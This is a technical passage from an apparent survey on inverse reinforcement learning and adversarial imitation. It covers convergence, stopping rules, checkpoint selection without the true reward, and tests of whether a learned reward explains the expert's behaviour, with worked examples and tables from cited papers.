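The RARO scores have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, which reflects the choice of test questions but not differences between training runs. The gaps for ties and for the shared model are 2.7 and 1.9 points, so they could easily be noise. Reusing old outputs is the best-supported device in the table, because its gap is 5.9 points and the training curve shows the cycling directly. RARO draws half of the critic's comparisons from a store of everything the policy has written and half from the current batch, which is the same remedy as Christiano's proposal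 to train against all past strategies.

The other two systems store old outputs differently. Fanconi and colleagues keep only the 50 most recent batches, so a trick older than that can come back. Damani and colleagues keep one store of recent answers and another sampled evenly from the whole history, and draw half of the discriminator's training batch from each.

There is a plausible reason for the tie option to help, although its measured benefit is small. If the critic returns a tie for every answer to a question, all the rewards are equal and GRPO gets no signal to change the policy. Ties therefore keep a policy that nearly matches the demonstrations from changing in response to noise. In the full method, about 70% of verdicts were ties after 150 steps. Learning stops for the same reason when the critic returns a tie every time, as it did when either old outputs or reasoning was removed.

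Fanconi and colleagues tested a 3B model with five clipping ranges and with no clipping. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 58%, and the unclipped version tied for the best score. Damani and colleagues use a reward that is bounded by design, because D lies between 0 and 1. They have a separate reason to avoid AIRL's log-odds, which are negative when the discriminator classifies the text as model-written. A correct answer could then earn less than a wrong one, which earns zero.

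Two of the untested devices adjust the discriminator's training in opposite directions. Fanconi and colleagues give the discriminator extra steps so that it keeps up with the policy, while Damani and colleagues stop updating it once its accuracy on the latest batch reaches 80%. Both could be right for their own systems, since GAIL can fail when the discriminator is too weak or too strong. RARO controls the balance by weighting the two losses. The critic's loss gets 8/9 of the total weight on DeepMath but only half on Countdown. Damani and colleagues say their engineering effort reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

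### A convergence theorem for a related game

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) does give a convergence theorem, but for a game with no expert to imitate. A process reward model judges each step of a solution. The generator tries to turn a correct step into an incorrect one that the reward model still accepts, while the reward model tries to classify every step correctly. Both players have an entropy bonus and a penalty for moving away from their starting policies. They use optimistic updates, which correct each gradient using the previous one. The theorem states that under these conditions the players converge to a unique equilibrium, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor each round.

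The argument has a gap even for idealised players. Juneja and colleagues reason that the regularisation makes each player's objective strongly concave in its own strategy, and that the game is therefore strongly monotone, which the convergence result requires. That inference works in a zero-sum game, because the terms that link the players cancel, but their game is not zero-sum. If the generator fails to corrupt a step, it loses 1 whatever the reward model's output, while the reward model gains or loses 1 depending on that output.

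In a small example of what can go wrong, one player chooses x to maximise xy − x²/4, and the other chooses y to maximise xy − y²/4. Each objective is strongly concave in the player's own variable, and x = y = 0 is an equilibrium. But if both players start at 0.1, each gradient is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so they move further from the equilibrium. With penalties of x² and y² instead, they would return to it. The theorem therefore requires regularisation strong enough to outweigh the part of the game that is not zero-sum.

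The trained system is even further from the theorem. The theorem concerns probabilities over all possible texts, whereas training adjusts the weights of two 8B language models. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, but the system estimates them from samples using PPO, and it updates one player for five steps while the other stays fixed. Juneja and colleagues say that the existence of an equilibrium in the space of policies doesn't guarantee that gradient training will find it, and they don't claim to have found it.

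Their ablation suggests that the two components are useful in practice. They used the reward model to guide GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Training of the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.2% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 80.9% |
| Without optimistic updates | 79.2% |
| Without either | 78.4% |

Removing either one loses most of the benefit of having both. However, the scores measure how useful the final reward model is, and that model could improve even if the players had not converged. The overall advantage may also be smaller than reported. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest trained alternative, but a plain average of the scores they list for four solver models and five benchmarks gives a gain of 2.3.

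## When should training stop?

An IRL run needs a rule for when to stop, and the rule limits what the user can claim about the result. One option is to stop when a measurement shows that the learner matches the expert. Another is to use a convergence bound to calculate the number of rounds in advance. Many experiments instead run for a number of rounds chosen out of habit or to limit compute. The last two look the same in code because both are loops with a maximum count.

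### The margin test

Abbeel and Ng built a measurement into the max-margin version of their algorithm. Each round, it computes

t = max over w of min over j of w · (μ(π_E) − μ(π_j))

where w has length at most 1 and j runs over all the policies found so far. For a given w, the minimum picks out the policy that does best against the expert. The maximum then finds the w under which even that policy trails the expert by the most. Training stops when t is at most ε.

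When the test passes, at least one of the policies comes within ε of the expert under any reward in the class, though that policy may differ from one reward to another. In the earlier driving example, t reaches zero once the learner has found the slow and careless policy C. A user who correctly stopped then but kept only the latest policy would get a bad driver.

Abbeel and Ng suggest two ways to choose the final policy. The designer can inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one, looking at no more than k + 1 of them for k features. Alternatively, a quadratic program can find the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's, and these will be within ε of the expert's.

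An even mixture of the policies in the four-move cycle doesn't match the expert, so the mixture's weights matter. The margin test would stop that run once the learner had tried always going left and always going right, because no reward puts the expert ahead of both. The quadratic program would then give those two policies weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and that mixture matches the expert exactly.

In maximum-entropy IRL, a similar rule is to stop training when the gradient is close to zero (Parr, 2024, *Learning From Observing Behavior*). For a linear reward, this means that the feature expectations nearly match. The test applies to the current policy, so the user doesn't need a mixture.

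Both tests compare the learner with the demonstrations, which are only a sample of the expert's behaviour. With 15 features, Abbeel and Ng's theorem needs about 19,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the shortfall is at most a tenth of the largest possible return. Their driving experiment used one two-minute recording per driving style. The theorem covers the worst case, and a long recording includes many traffic situations, but a very small t may still show only that the learner matches the recording.

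### Counting rounds

Training for a number of rounds computed from a bound guarantees the quality of the average policy without any measurement, provided that the run meets the bound's assumptions. The assumption about the inner loop's accuracy is especially hard to check. In the earlier example, MWAL needed 1,037 rounds to limit the shortfall to 30 with an exact inner loop. If the inner loop falls 6 short of the best return, the same number of rounds limits the shortfall only to 36, and extra rounds can never bring that limit below 6. To measure this gap, the user would have to know the best possible return for each reward, which the inner loop failed to find.

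MWAL's update factor also depends on the planned number of rounds, so its bound doesn't directly cover a run that stops earlier or later than planned.

Stopping after a number of iterations chosen from habit may work well, but it guarantees nothing. For example, Abbeel and Ng ran 30 iterations for each driving style, then picked a policy by inspection. With 15 features and a tolerance of 0.1, their bound would require about 11,000 iterations, even if they knew the expert's feature expectations exactly. They published six of the 15 feature values for each expert and each chosen policy, from which we can calculate how close the policies came.

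| Demonstrated style | Distance from the expert on the six features |
|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.05 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.19 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.05 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.04 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.01 |

The same budget of 30 produced very different accuracy. In the second style, the expert spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32%. The learner still hit many cars, so a person watching it might reasonably accept the policy, but they could not infer this difference from the budget alone.

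The Python library mlpy implements Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with both a threshold on t and a maximum number of iterations. Its documentation treats reaching the maximum as convergence, on the assumption that "a policy close enough to the experts demonstrations was found", but reaching the maximum doesn't establish that. In the version of the learner that updates its model of the environment between iterations, the learning function returns "true" in either case. If the user allows 30 iterations and t is still 0.4 at the end, this version reports success. The ordinary version returns no value, so the user has to check the log to see whether t met the threshold.

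The default settings make this confusion more likely. mlpy's default threshold is the rounding precision of the computer's arithmetic, about 2 × 10^−16, but it estimates the learner's feature expectations from only 100 sampled runs. For that threshold, Abbeel and Ng's bound exceeds 10^35 iterations, so most runs will probably stop at the maximum number of iterations. By default, mlpy also acts on the latest policy, although t in its default method is the distance from the expert to a mixture of policies. If it stopped after the third policy in the driving example, it would use policy C.

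### The last policy of a cycling run

If the players are cycling, the final policy depends on where in the cycle the last round falls. In the two-action game with alternating gradient steps of size 0.1, starting from p = 0.5 and w = 0, each cycle takes about 63 rounds.

| Rounds | Last policy goes left | Mixture of all policies goes left |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70% | 57% |
| 32 | 90% | 70% |
| 48 | 69% | 74% |
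| 64 | 50% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 70% |
| 1,030 | 86% | 70% |

More rounds of training improve the mixture of policies but not the last policy. A user who stops after 16 rounds matches the expert's 70% by luck, and one who stops after 1,000 gets a poor policy.

The alternative to the mixture is to save policies during training and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues return the policy with the lowest validation error in their pseudocode for both primal and dual IRL. This works well in the run above because the learner passes through 70% twice in each lap. It fails in the version with exact best responses because neither of the two policies in the cycle is close to the expert's.

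Choosing a single policy is better justified for primal methods than for dual methods. In a primal method, the reward player best-responds to each policy in turn, so the regret argument bounds the average of the individual policies' worst-case gaps. At least one policy has a gap no larger than this average, and the gaps the reward player has already computed show which one. Swamy and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for one version of their reset method, which they run until the average training error falls below a threshold. A dual method's guarantee covers only the mixture of its policies, so a user who picks one of them by validation error is relying on that measurement alone.

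A good policy also doesn't show that the players have settled. After 16 rounds in the table, the policy is almost perfect but w is 0.4. A new policy trained on that reward without an entropy bonus would always go left. A user who wants to reuse the reward therefore needs a different test for when to stop training.

### Choosing without the true reward

Researchers usually test imitation methods in environments whose true reward they know, so they can use it to choose settings and policies. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) object in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that anyone who had the true reward could train on it directly and would not need imitation.

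They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks to see which substitutes work. They used three training methods: behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation, and PWIL, which uses a reward based on the distance between the learner's and expert's behaviour. For each method and task, they tried 100 combinations of settings with five random seeds. They then simulated practitioners who try 25 combinations and keep the best according to one measure.

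The most reliable measure was the Wasserstein distance between the states the learner visits and those in the demonstrations. This is roughly how far one would have to move the learner's states to turn them into the demonstrator's. Choosing both the method and its settings by this measure gave returns close to the demonstrator's on the walking and robot-hand tasks.

Comparing the learner's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states worked less well, because it doesn't account for where those actions lead. The return under the learned reward was usually an even worse measure. In adversarial imitation, that reward changes during training, so scores from different rounds aren't comparable. On the robot-hand tasks, all three methods did much better when the researchers used the true reward to choose settings, which suggests that published results can overestimate how well these methods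 work in practice.

Hussenot and colleagues also considered borrowing settings from a similar task with a known reward. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), AIRL's reward function worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, but a different one worked best with human demonstrations. Borrowed settings may therefore work poorly with human demonstrations if they were tuned on trained agents.

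Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, compared selection with and without the true reward for four methods that learn from recorded states without the expert's actions. Each method needed its own criterion:

| Method | Policy kept when the true reward is unknown |
|---|---|
| OPOLO (adversarial) | Lowest policy loss, or highest learned reward over ten epochs |
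| f-IRL | Lowest estimated divergence from the expert's states over ten epochs |
| FORM | Highest return under its learned reward |
| SOIL-TDM (their own) | Lowest policy loss, which estimates the divergence from the expert's runs |

Boborzi and colleagues ran their tests on five simulated robots, with one to ten expert trajectories and three training runs per setting. When they chose policies without the true reward, those from OPOLO and f-IRL varied widely in quality. SOIL-TDM matched or beat the other methods except in three cases, two on the humanoid and one on the walker. FORM was more stable than the adversarial methods but usually scored lower with only one or two trajectories. When they chose policies by the true reward instead, SOIL-TDM was still competitive, but they consider its advantage greatest when that reward is unavailable.

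SOIL-TDM trains its policy and its models to reduce the same divergence, so its loss keeps the same meaning throughout training. In OPOLO, a lower policy loss may mean that the policy has improved or that the discriminator has got worse. However, the comparison doesn't separate the quality of a method from the quality of its selection criterion. Three runs are also few for judging how much results vary.

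SOIL-TDM's criterion is better for ranking policies than for deciding when one is good enough. A true divergence can't be negative, but the estimate sometimes was negative because small errors in the learned models add up over about 500 steps. A user therefore can't rely on the loss to show when the learner has met a tolerance of, say, 0.1.

Another approach is to use a reward whose meaning doesn't depend on the current policy. In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) train a classifier to predict whether one state can be reached from another in a single step. Their reward favours states from which the learner can reach a demonstrated state. The states reachable from a given state don't change as the policy improves, which may explain why their reward correlated with the true reward well enough to replace it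 when choosing policies.

### When running the policy is expensive

Measuring which states a learner visits requires running it, which is easy in a simulator but slow and possibly dangerous on a physical robot. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) study how to rank saved policies (checkpoints) using only recorded demonstrations. Their policies imitate demonstrations directly, without a reward player, but an IRL user who can't run every checkpoint has the same problem.

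They ranked 12 checkpoints from each of 80 training runs on simulated manipulation tasks. Each criterion used the same ten held-out demonstrations.

| Criterion | Rank correlation with success | Picked the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% |
| Distance from the range of nearby expert actions | 0.60 | 25% |
| The policy's training loss on held-out data | 0.52 | 31% |
| Squared error in the actions | −0.22 | 0% |

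Random choice would have picked the best checkpoint about 8% of the time, so squared error was worse than guessing. Squared error penalises harmless differences, and its average can hide a single fatal mistake. It also gives credit for good actions in later demonstrated states, even though the robot would never have reached those states after a serious mistake.

RACE does not penalize a difference that is no larger than the differences between demonstrated actions in similar states. A larger difference lowers the score for that step, and RACE multiplies the scores into a running product over the demonstration. Suppose a policy scores 1 at every step of a 100-step demonstration except one, where it scores 0.1. The running product averages 0.18 over the demonstration if that step is step 10, and 0.90 if it is step 90.

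The intervals around these results are wide. For the held-out training loss, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.93. RACE also relies on the assumption that good behaviour stays near a demonstration, so it could underrate a learner that succeeds in a different way.

### How recent papers use their budgets

Several papers from 2026 set a training budget and then choose a checkpoint within it. They train policies on known rewards, so choosing a checkpoint is easier than in IRL. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) trained for 125 iterations and tested a checkpoint every 25 on a development set of 150 examples. Checkpoint 100 did best, and the researchers fixed that choice before the final evaluation on a separate set of 945 examples. *PragReST* (2026) saved a checkpoint at every step and chose the one with the highest accuracy on a fixed set separate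 from both the training data and the test benchmarks.

*A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to balance on one leg. Success varied widely between neighbouring checkpoints long after the training reward had levelled off, and the best checkpoint was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward. The researchers found it by testing every checkpoint on their benchmark. They report that checkpoint's results throughout, so the results may look somewhat better than they would on a fresh test.

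This bias can be large. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) tuned each method by its highest average reward across ten evaluations of ten runs each. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time and never changes during training. On average, the best of its ten evaluations will have a success rate of 74%. Taking the maximum may still be a sensible way to choose settings, but the user needs new runs to estimate how good the chosen policy is.

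### Combining a budget with a test

A practical rule uses the budget to limit cost and a measurement to decide whether training has succeeded:

```
divide the demonstrations into training, validation and test sets
choose a tolerance ε and a maximum number of rounds N
repeat for at most N rounds:
    update both players and save the policy
    at regular intervals:
        find the saved policy or mixture closest to the validation set
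        stop if its gap is at most ε
measure the chosen policy or mixture on the test set, using new runs
report its gap, and whether the tolerance or the budget ended training
```

For a linear reward, the gap can be the distance between feature expectations. With neural networks there is no fixed list of features, so the distance between visited states is a reasonable substitute if the learner can run in a simulator. The tolerance then limits the difference in behaviour but doesn't directly bound the loss under the true reward. A user who can deploy only one network should compare single policies rather than mixtures.

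The tolerance ε shouldn't be smaller than the noise in the demonstrations. In the two-action game, an estimate of the expert's share of lefts from 100 held-out choices has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.09. With a tolerance of 0.01, the policies that passed would mostly be ones that happened to match the sample. If training reaches the limit N before the gap falls to ε, the user can still deploy the best policy found, but should describe the run as unconverged and report the measured gap.

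## What does the expert's return under the learned reward show?

The measurements in the previous section test the policy by comparing the learner's behaviour with the expert's. A run also produces a reward, and one way to test it is to compute the expert's return under it. If the reward explains the expert's behaviour, no other policy should have a much higher return. This check covers only one of the two parts of the duality gap, so the other part can still be large when a run passes.

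### Splitting the duality gap

The duality gap adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Let J*(r) be the highest return that any policy can reach under r. For a final policy π and a final reward r, the two gains are

```
reward player:   max over r′ of L(π, r′)  −  L(π, r)
policy player:   J*(r)  −  J(π, r)
```

L(π, r) is J(π_E, r) − J(π, r), so the learner's return J(π, r) cancels when we add the two lines:

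duality gap = max over r′ of L(π, r′) + [ J*(r) − J(π_E, r) ]

The first term is the learned policy's worst imitation gap, which doesn't depend on the learned reward. The bracketed term is how far the expert's return falls short of the best return under the learned reward, and it doesn't depend on the learned policy. Neither term can be negative if R contains the zero reward and the learner could in principle play the expert's policy, so under those conditions the duality gap is small only if both terms are small.

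In the two-action game, the best policy earns |w| and the expert earns 0.4w, so the shortfall is |w| − 0.4w. The table covers the run with alternating gradient steps from the previous section.

| Rounds | p | w | Gap under the current reward | Worst imitation gap | Expert's shortfall | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
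| 48 | 0.69 | −0.40 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

The learner and the expert have nearly equal returns under the current reward in every row, but none of these pairs of policy and reward is close to equilibrium. After 16 rounds, the policy is almost perfect but the reward is poor. After 32 rounds, the expert's shortfall is small only because the reward is close to zero.

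### Why measure a shortfall?

IRL theorists often study only the feasible set, which contains the rewards that make the expert exactly optimal. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) instead propose grading each reward by how far the expert's return under it falls below the best possible return. They show that the feasible set is much harder to estimate than this shortfall.

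The proof uses a task with a varying starting state and a single decision between two actions. In every state, the reward is θ for the first action and 0 for the second. If the expert always takes the first action, any θ from 0 to 1 makes the expert optimal. If the expert takes the second action in even one state, only θ = 0 does. A learner therefore has to observe the expert's action in every state to determine the feasible set. With 10,000 equally likely states and θ = 1, however, that one exception lowers the expert's average return by only 0.0001, so an estimate of the shortfall that missed it would still be nearly right.

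Lazzati and colleagues prove that any reliable method for estimating the feasible set can need at least as many samples of the expert's choices as there are states, even when the rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. Their algorithm estimates the shortfall instead, and in such environments the amount of exploration it needs depends on the number of features and the length of the task, but not on the number of states.

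They also cover experts who make mistakes. Suppose a user knows that the expert's return is between 2 and 5 below the best possible. Then a reward under which the expert achieves the best possible return is also wrong, because it treats the expert's mistakes as intended.

### Running the check

```
freeze the learned reward r
score held-out demonstrations under r               →  J(π_E, r)
train new policies on r from several random starts,
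    and keep the one with the highest return        →  J(π_new, r)
score a policy that acts at random                  →  J(π_rand, r)

           J(π_E, r) − J(π_rand, r)
score  =  ———————————————————————————
          J(π_new, r) − J(π_rand, r)
```

The demonstrations must be held out because the reward player chose r partly to make the training demonstrations score well. Many benchmark experiments use a single expert trajectory, which leaves nothing to hold out. The new policy stands in for the best response to r. The policy from the IRL run is a weaker substitute because it trained on a series of earlier rewards and may not have fully adapted to the last one.

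Without the division, the result would depend on the reward's scale, because doubling every reward doubles the shortfall. A score of 1 means the expert does as well as the new policy, and a score of 0 means the expert does no better than acting at random. If the new policy barely beats the random one, the denominator is close to zero and the reward provides almost no guidance on what to do.

If the IRL run used an entropy bonus, the comparison should add β times the entropy to each return. The shortfall then needs no rescaling by a random policy. Dividing it by β gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's runs to those of the soft-optimal policy, by the identity that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use to link the min-max problem to maximum likelihood. The user must estimate the expert's entropy from the demonstrations. This is easy with two actions but harder with a robot's continuous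 movements, which require a model of the expert's action probabilities.

The procedure also assumes that the new policy can act in the environment or a simulator. With only recorded data, J*(r) may depend on states that the recordings don't cover. For this case, Lazzati and colleagues define more cautious versions of the shortfall, but their algorithm handles only small finite environments.

### Reading the result

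The new policy may fall short of the best return too, so the measured difference mixes two quantities:

J(π_new, r) − J(π_E, r) = (expert's shortfall) − (new policy's shortfall)

If the expert scores well below the new policy, the expert's shortfall must be large, unless the difference is sampling noise. The reward may be wrong, as in the two-action game after 48 rounds, when it favoured going right. Or the new policy may be exploiting the reward by finding states that a reward network scores highly only because it never trained on anything similar. The user can tell these cases apart by checking which states give the new policy its extra reward. If those states appear in neither the demonstrations nor the learner's training runs, that suggests exploitation.

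If the expert scores higher than the new policy under the learned reward, the new policy is not a best response. Usually the policy needs more training, or its training got stuck. The expert may also be able to do something the learner can't, like the human who collects stars in Christiano's video game.

Luck can produce the same result. In the earlier gambling example, the min-max method estimated the prize's worth at about 2.8 from ten lucky demonstrations. With β = 1 and entropy included, the best achievable return under that reward is 1.61, but those ten demonstrations score 1.80, so the expert appears to beat the best possible policy. In a large held-out sample, where half the gambles win, the expert would score 1.39. That is 0.22 below the best achievable return, so the reward doesn't fully explain the expert, but this gap can't be seen in the ten demonstrations used to learn it.

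A good reward should give the expert and the new policy equal scores, but a bad reward can do so too. If the expert and an undertrained new policy both fall 10 short of the best possible score under the learned reward, their scores are equal. A constant reward also gives equal scores in a task of fixed length. Even an informative reward under which the expert's shortfall is tiny can lead to terrible behaviour. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) shows this with an example in which the expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup that she hates, and always eats the muffin.

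| | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Expert's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Reward A | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Reward B | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Reward C | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The check rightly rejects reward C but can't distinguish A from B. The normalised score doesn't help, because it is 0.985 for both. A policy trained on A eats the cake and loses 0.01 of true reward, while one trained on B eats the soup and loses 2. The expert never chose the cake or the soup, so her behaviour doesn't show which she prefers. The user can still notice the problem by comparing the new policy's behaviour with the expert's, which amounts to measuring the other part of the duality gap for the new policy. But both policies fail this comparison, including the harmless one that eats cake.

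### The two-action game with entropy

In the two-action game with β = 1, the soft-optimal policy matches the expert at w = 0.424. The expert's return under this reward is 0.4 × 0.424 = 0.169. Its choices have an entropy of 0.611, so its return with the bonus is 0.780. The best achievable value is

log(exp(0.424) + exp(−0.424)) = 0.780

so the shortfall is zero and the reward passes.

We would also reject this reward if we ignored entropy in the comparison, because a policy that always goes left earns 0.424, which is 0.254 more than the expert earns. The table gives both comparisons for three other rewards.

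| w | Expert | Best policy | Shortfall | Expert with entropy | Soft optimum | Shortfall with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.424 | −0.169 | 0.424 | 0.593 | 0.441 | 0.780 | 0.339 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.424 | 0.169 | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.800 | 0.480 | 0.931 | 0.984 | 0.053 |

Without entropy, only the zero reward passes. The normalised score is 0.4 for every positive w, so it doesn't distinguish 0.1 from 0.8. With entropy, the zero reward fails because it predicts that the expert goes left 50% of the time, which is too low, and the reward at w = 0.8 fails because it predicts 83%, which is too high.

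A user who can't estimate the expert's entropy can train the new policy with the entropy bonus, then leave the bonus out when comparing its return with the expert's. At w = 0.424, the new policy goes left 70% of the time and earns 0.169, the same as the expert. At w = 0.8, it earns 0.53 and the expert earns 0.32. The zero reward passes this test too, and with several features, two quite different behaviours can earn the same return.

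### Retraining from scratch

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, trained new policies on rewards recovered by a GAIL-style method. They used simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 expert trajectories per task, and scored the new policies with the true reward. Even in the environment where the expert had acted, the new policy's return on Ant was negative, and the policies for Hopper, Walker and Humanoid stopped improving well before they were optimal.

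Sapora and colleagues attribute the failure to the short inner loop. Older methods train a policy to completion on each reward, so the final reward has already produced a good policy. With GAIL, nobody has tested whether the final reward can train a policy on its own.

Even a complete inner loop isn't enough without an entropy bonus, as the two-action game showed. GAIL's reward becomes constant as the learner approaches the expert, so its failure to train a new policy may also result from successful imitation.

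Sapora and colleagues made three main changes to keep the reward informative:

- They trained the discriminator on stored runs from all past policies, so that it would not forget what it had learned about them.
- They trained five policies, each with its own discriminator, and averaged the discriminators' rewards. This limits the damage if one discriminator gives a very high score to a state it has never seen.
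- They occasionally replaced a policy with a randomly initialised one, more often early in training. The discriminator then keeps seeing the clumsy behaviour that a new policy will start with. (FILTER's resets are different, because they start the current policy in expert states.)

They measured the correlation between the recovered reward and the true reward in the states the learner visited.

| Method | One policy | Five policies |
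|---|---|---|
| Plain IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| With a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| With a penalty on large network weights | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| With stored runs | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| With policy resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| EvIL, which combines the changes | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| EvIL without policy resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Resets helped the most. With five policies, adding resets alone brought the correlation to within 0.04 of EvIL's, a gap only slightly larger than the standard errors of about 0.02 and 0.03. A larger network made the results worse, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the poor rewards. With these changes, new policies did much better in every environment, though they still learned slowly on Walker and Ant.

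Correlation is an imperfect measure of reward quality. Potential shaping can lower it without changing which policy is best. A high correlation in the states the learner visited is also weak evidence about states it never reached, which a new policy may visit.

Shaping also explains how a correct reward can fail a retraining test. Adding a shaping term hardly changes the imitation gap, so the IRL game does not select for rewards that are easy to learn from. One reward might give a signal at every step towards a goal, and another only at the end. Both can have the same best policy, but a new learner may never find it under the second. If it doesn't, the expert scores higher than the new policy on the expert-return check.

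EvIL therefore adds a second stage that searches for a useful shaping term. It creates 64 random variations of the current term, trains a policy for a while with each, and moves the term towards the variations that produced the fastest learning. Sapora and colleagues repeated this 300 times, for a total of about 19,000 partial training runs, so the method is practical only with a simulator that needs little compute. New policies trained with the resulting term matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. On Ant, they scored thousands of points more than policies trained on the IRL reward alone.

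New policies trained on a learned reward don't always perform poorly. In *f-IRL* (2020), researchers had already trained new policies to convergence on rewards learned from a single expert trajectory. The table gives true returns as a fraction of the expert's. The f-IRL figures are averages over three versions of the method.

| Task | Maximum-entropy IRL: original policy | New policy | f-IRL: original policy | New policy |
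|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Ant | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The new policies were about as good as the ones from the IRL runs, and better on Ant, where the original policy had not finished learning from the reward. AIRL did badly. On Half-Cheetah, its original policy scored 0.19 and a new one scored −0.03.

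These results fit Sapora and colleagues' explanation, because f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL both train the policy with an entropy bonus and give it more training on each reward. But the two papers used different simulators, reinforcement learning algorithms and numbers of demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Later work has focused more on changed environments. Sapora and colleagues made the robots take a random action 5% of the time and, in a harder test, changed the robots' limb lengths. In both tests, EvIL's shaped reward produced better policies than behavioural cloning or the unshaped reward. Chen and colleagues learned a reward for a simulated lunar lander, then trained a policy on it with wind added. Most of the landings they show succeeded, but some failed.

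### Other checks

A discriminator's accuracy estimates the first part of the duality gap, but the discriminator from the IRL run is unreliable for this because it may have stopped improving or lost the ability to detect old mistakes. It is safer to freeze the policy, train a new classifier on it, and test that classifier on held-out runs.

Even then, the accuracy depends on how many decisions the classifier is given at once. Suppose the learner in the two-action game always goes left. A classifier given one decision can be right at most 65% of the time, which might suggest fairly good imitation. Given 20 decisions from the same source, it can be right more than 99.9% of the time, because the expert almost never goes left 20 times in a row.

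A plot of the learner's return over the rounds can show a cycle as swings that don't die down. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because a discriminator that has stalled at one half can also produce one. Scoring all the saved policies under one saved reward helps, because differences in return then come only from the policies. However, this won't reveal differences that the chosen reward ignores.

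A related test, which needs no new training, scores old policies under the newest reward. If an old policy outscores the expert, the expert's shortfall is at least the difference between their scores. In the two-action run after 48 rounds, the starting policy scores 0 and the expert scores −0.16, so the shortfall is at least 0.16. Its actual value is 0.56. The test can miss a shortfall entirely if no old policy outscores the expert.

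The same idea works for the first part of the gap if we evaluate the newest policy under old rewards. After 64 rounds, the learner's return is 0.16 below the expert's under the reward saved at round 16. Rescaling that reward to its limit of w = 1 increases the difference to 0.40, which is the exact worst-case gap in this case.

Researchers who train generative adversarial networks sometimes estimate the whole duality gap. They freeze one network, train the other against it, and then swap roles. Boborzi and colleagues point out that this is difficult in adversarial imitation, because the environment usually provides no gradients for training the policy. Reinforcement learning can train the policy without those gradients, but this takes a full training run. The expert-return check already includes that run, so estimating the full gap only requires adding a new classifier.

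Weak opponents make this estimate too small. A new policy that hasn't found the best return makes the expert's shortfall look smaller than it is, and a classifier that misses a difference does the same to the imitation gap. A large estimate, measured on enough held-out data, is therefore good evidence that the players are not at equilibrium. A small estimate is convincing evidence that they are near equilibrium only if the user has reason to trust the training of both opponents.

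Small test environments avoid this problem, because the user can compute J*(r) exactly. Chen and colleagues used a 7-by-7 grid where the true reward is the negative distance to a target, so they could compare it directly with the reward their method recovered. More computation is unlikely to fix an algorithm that fails in such an environment, but an algorithm that succeeds there may still fail with larger networks and noisier data.

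Changing the dynamics tests whether the reward captures the expert's goal rather than its habits. In *f-IRL*, researchers disabled two of Ant's legs and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The policies scored 141 with f-IRL's reward and 146 with maximum-entropy IRL's, compared with 316 for the true reward. In the original environment, the same methods had produced new policies with about 80% of the expert's return. A reward that works in one changed environment may still fail in another. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition on the dynamics that determines whether success is guaranteed. If the condition fails, some reward will fit the experts in two environments perfectly and still produce a suboptimal policy in a third.

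### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Expert far below the new policy, which visits unfamiliar states | The new policy exploits errors in the reward | Score those states with several separately trained rewards and look for disagreement |
| Expert far below the new policy, in familiar states | A wrong reward, or a comparison that ignores entropy | Repeat with entropy, then with the average reward from all rounds |
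| Expert above the new policy | Too little training, a poorly shaped reward, or lucky demonstrations | Train longer from several starts, then score new demonstrations |
| Expert, new policy and random policy all equal | A nearly constant reward | Test the original policy separately, and don't reuse the reward |
| Expert and new policy equal, but they behave differently | The reward doesn't separate the two behaviours | Collect demonstrations in a second environment |
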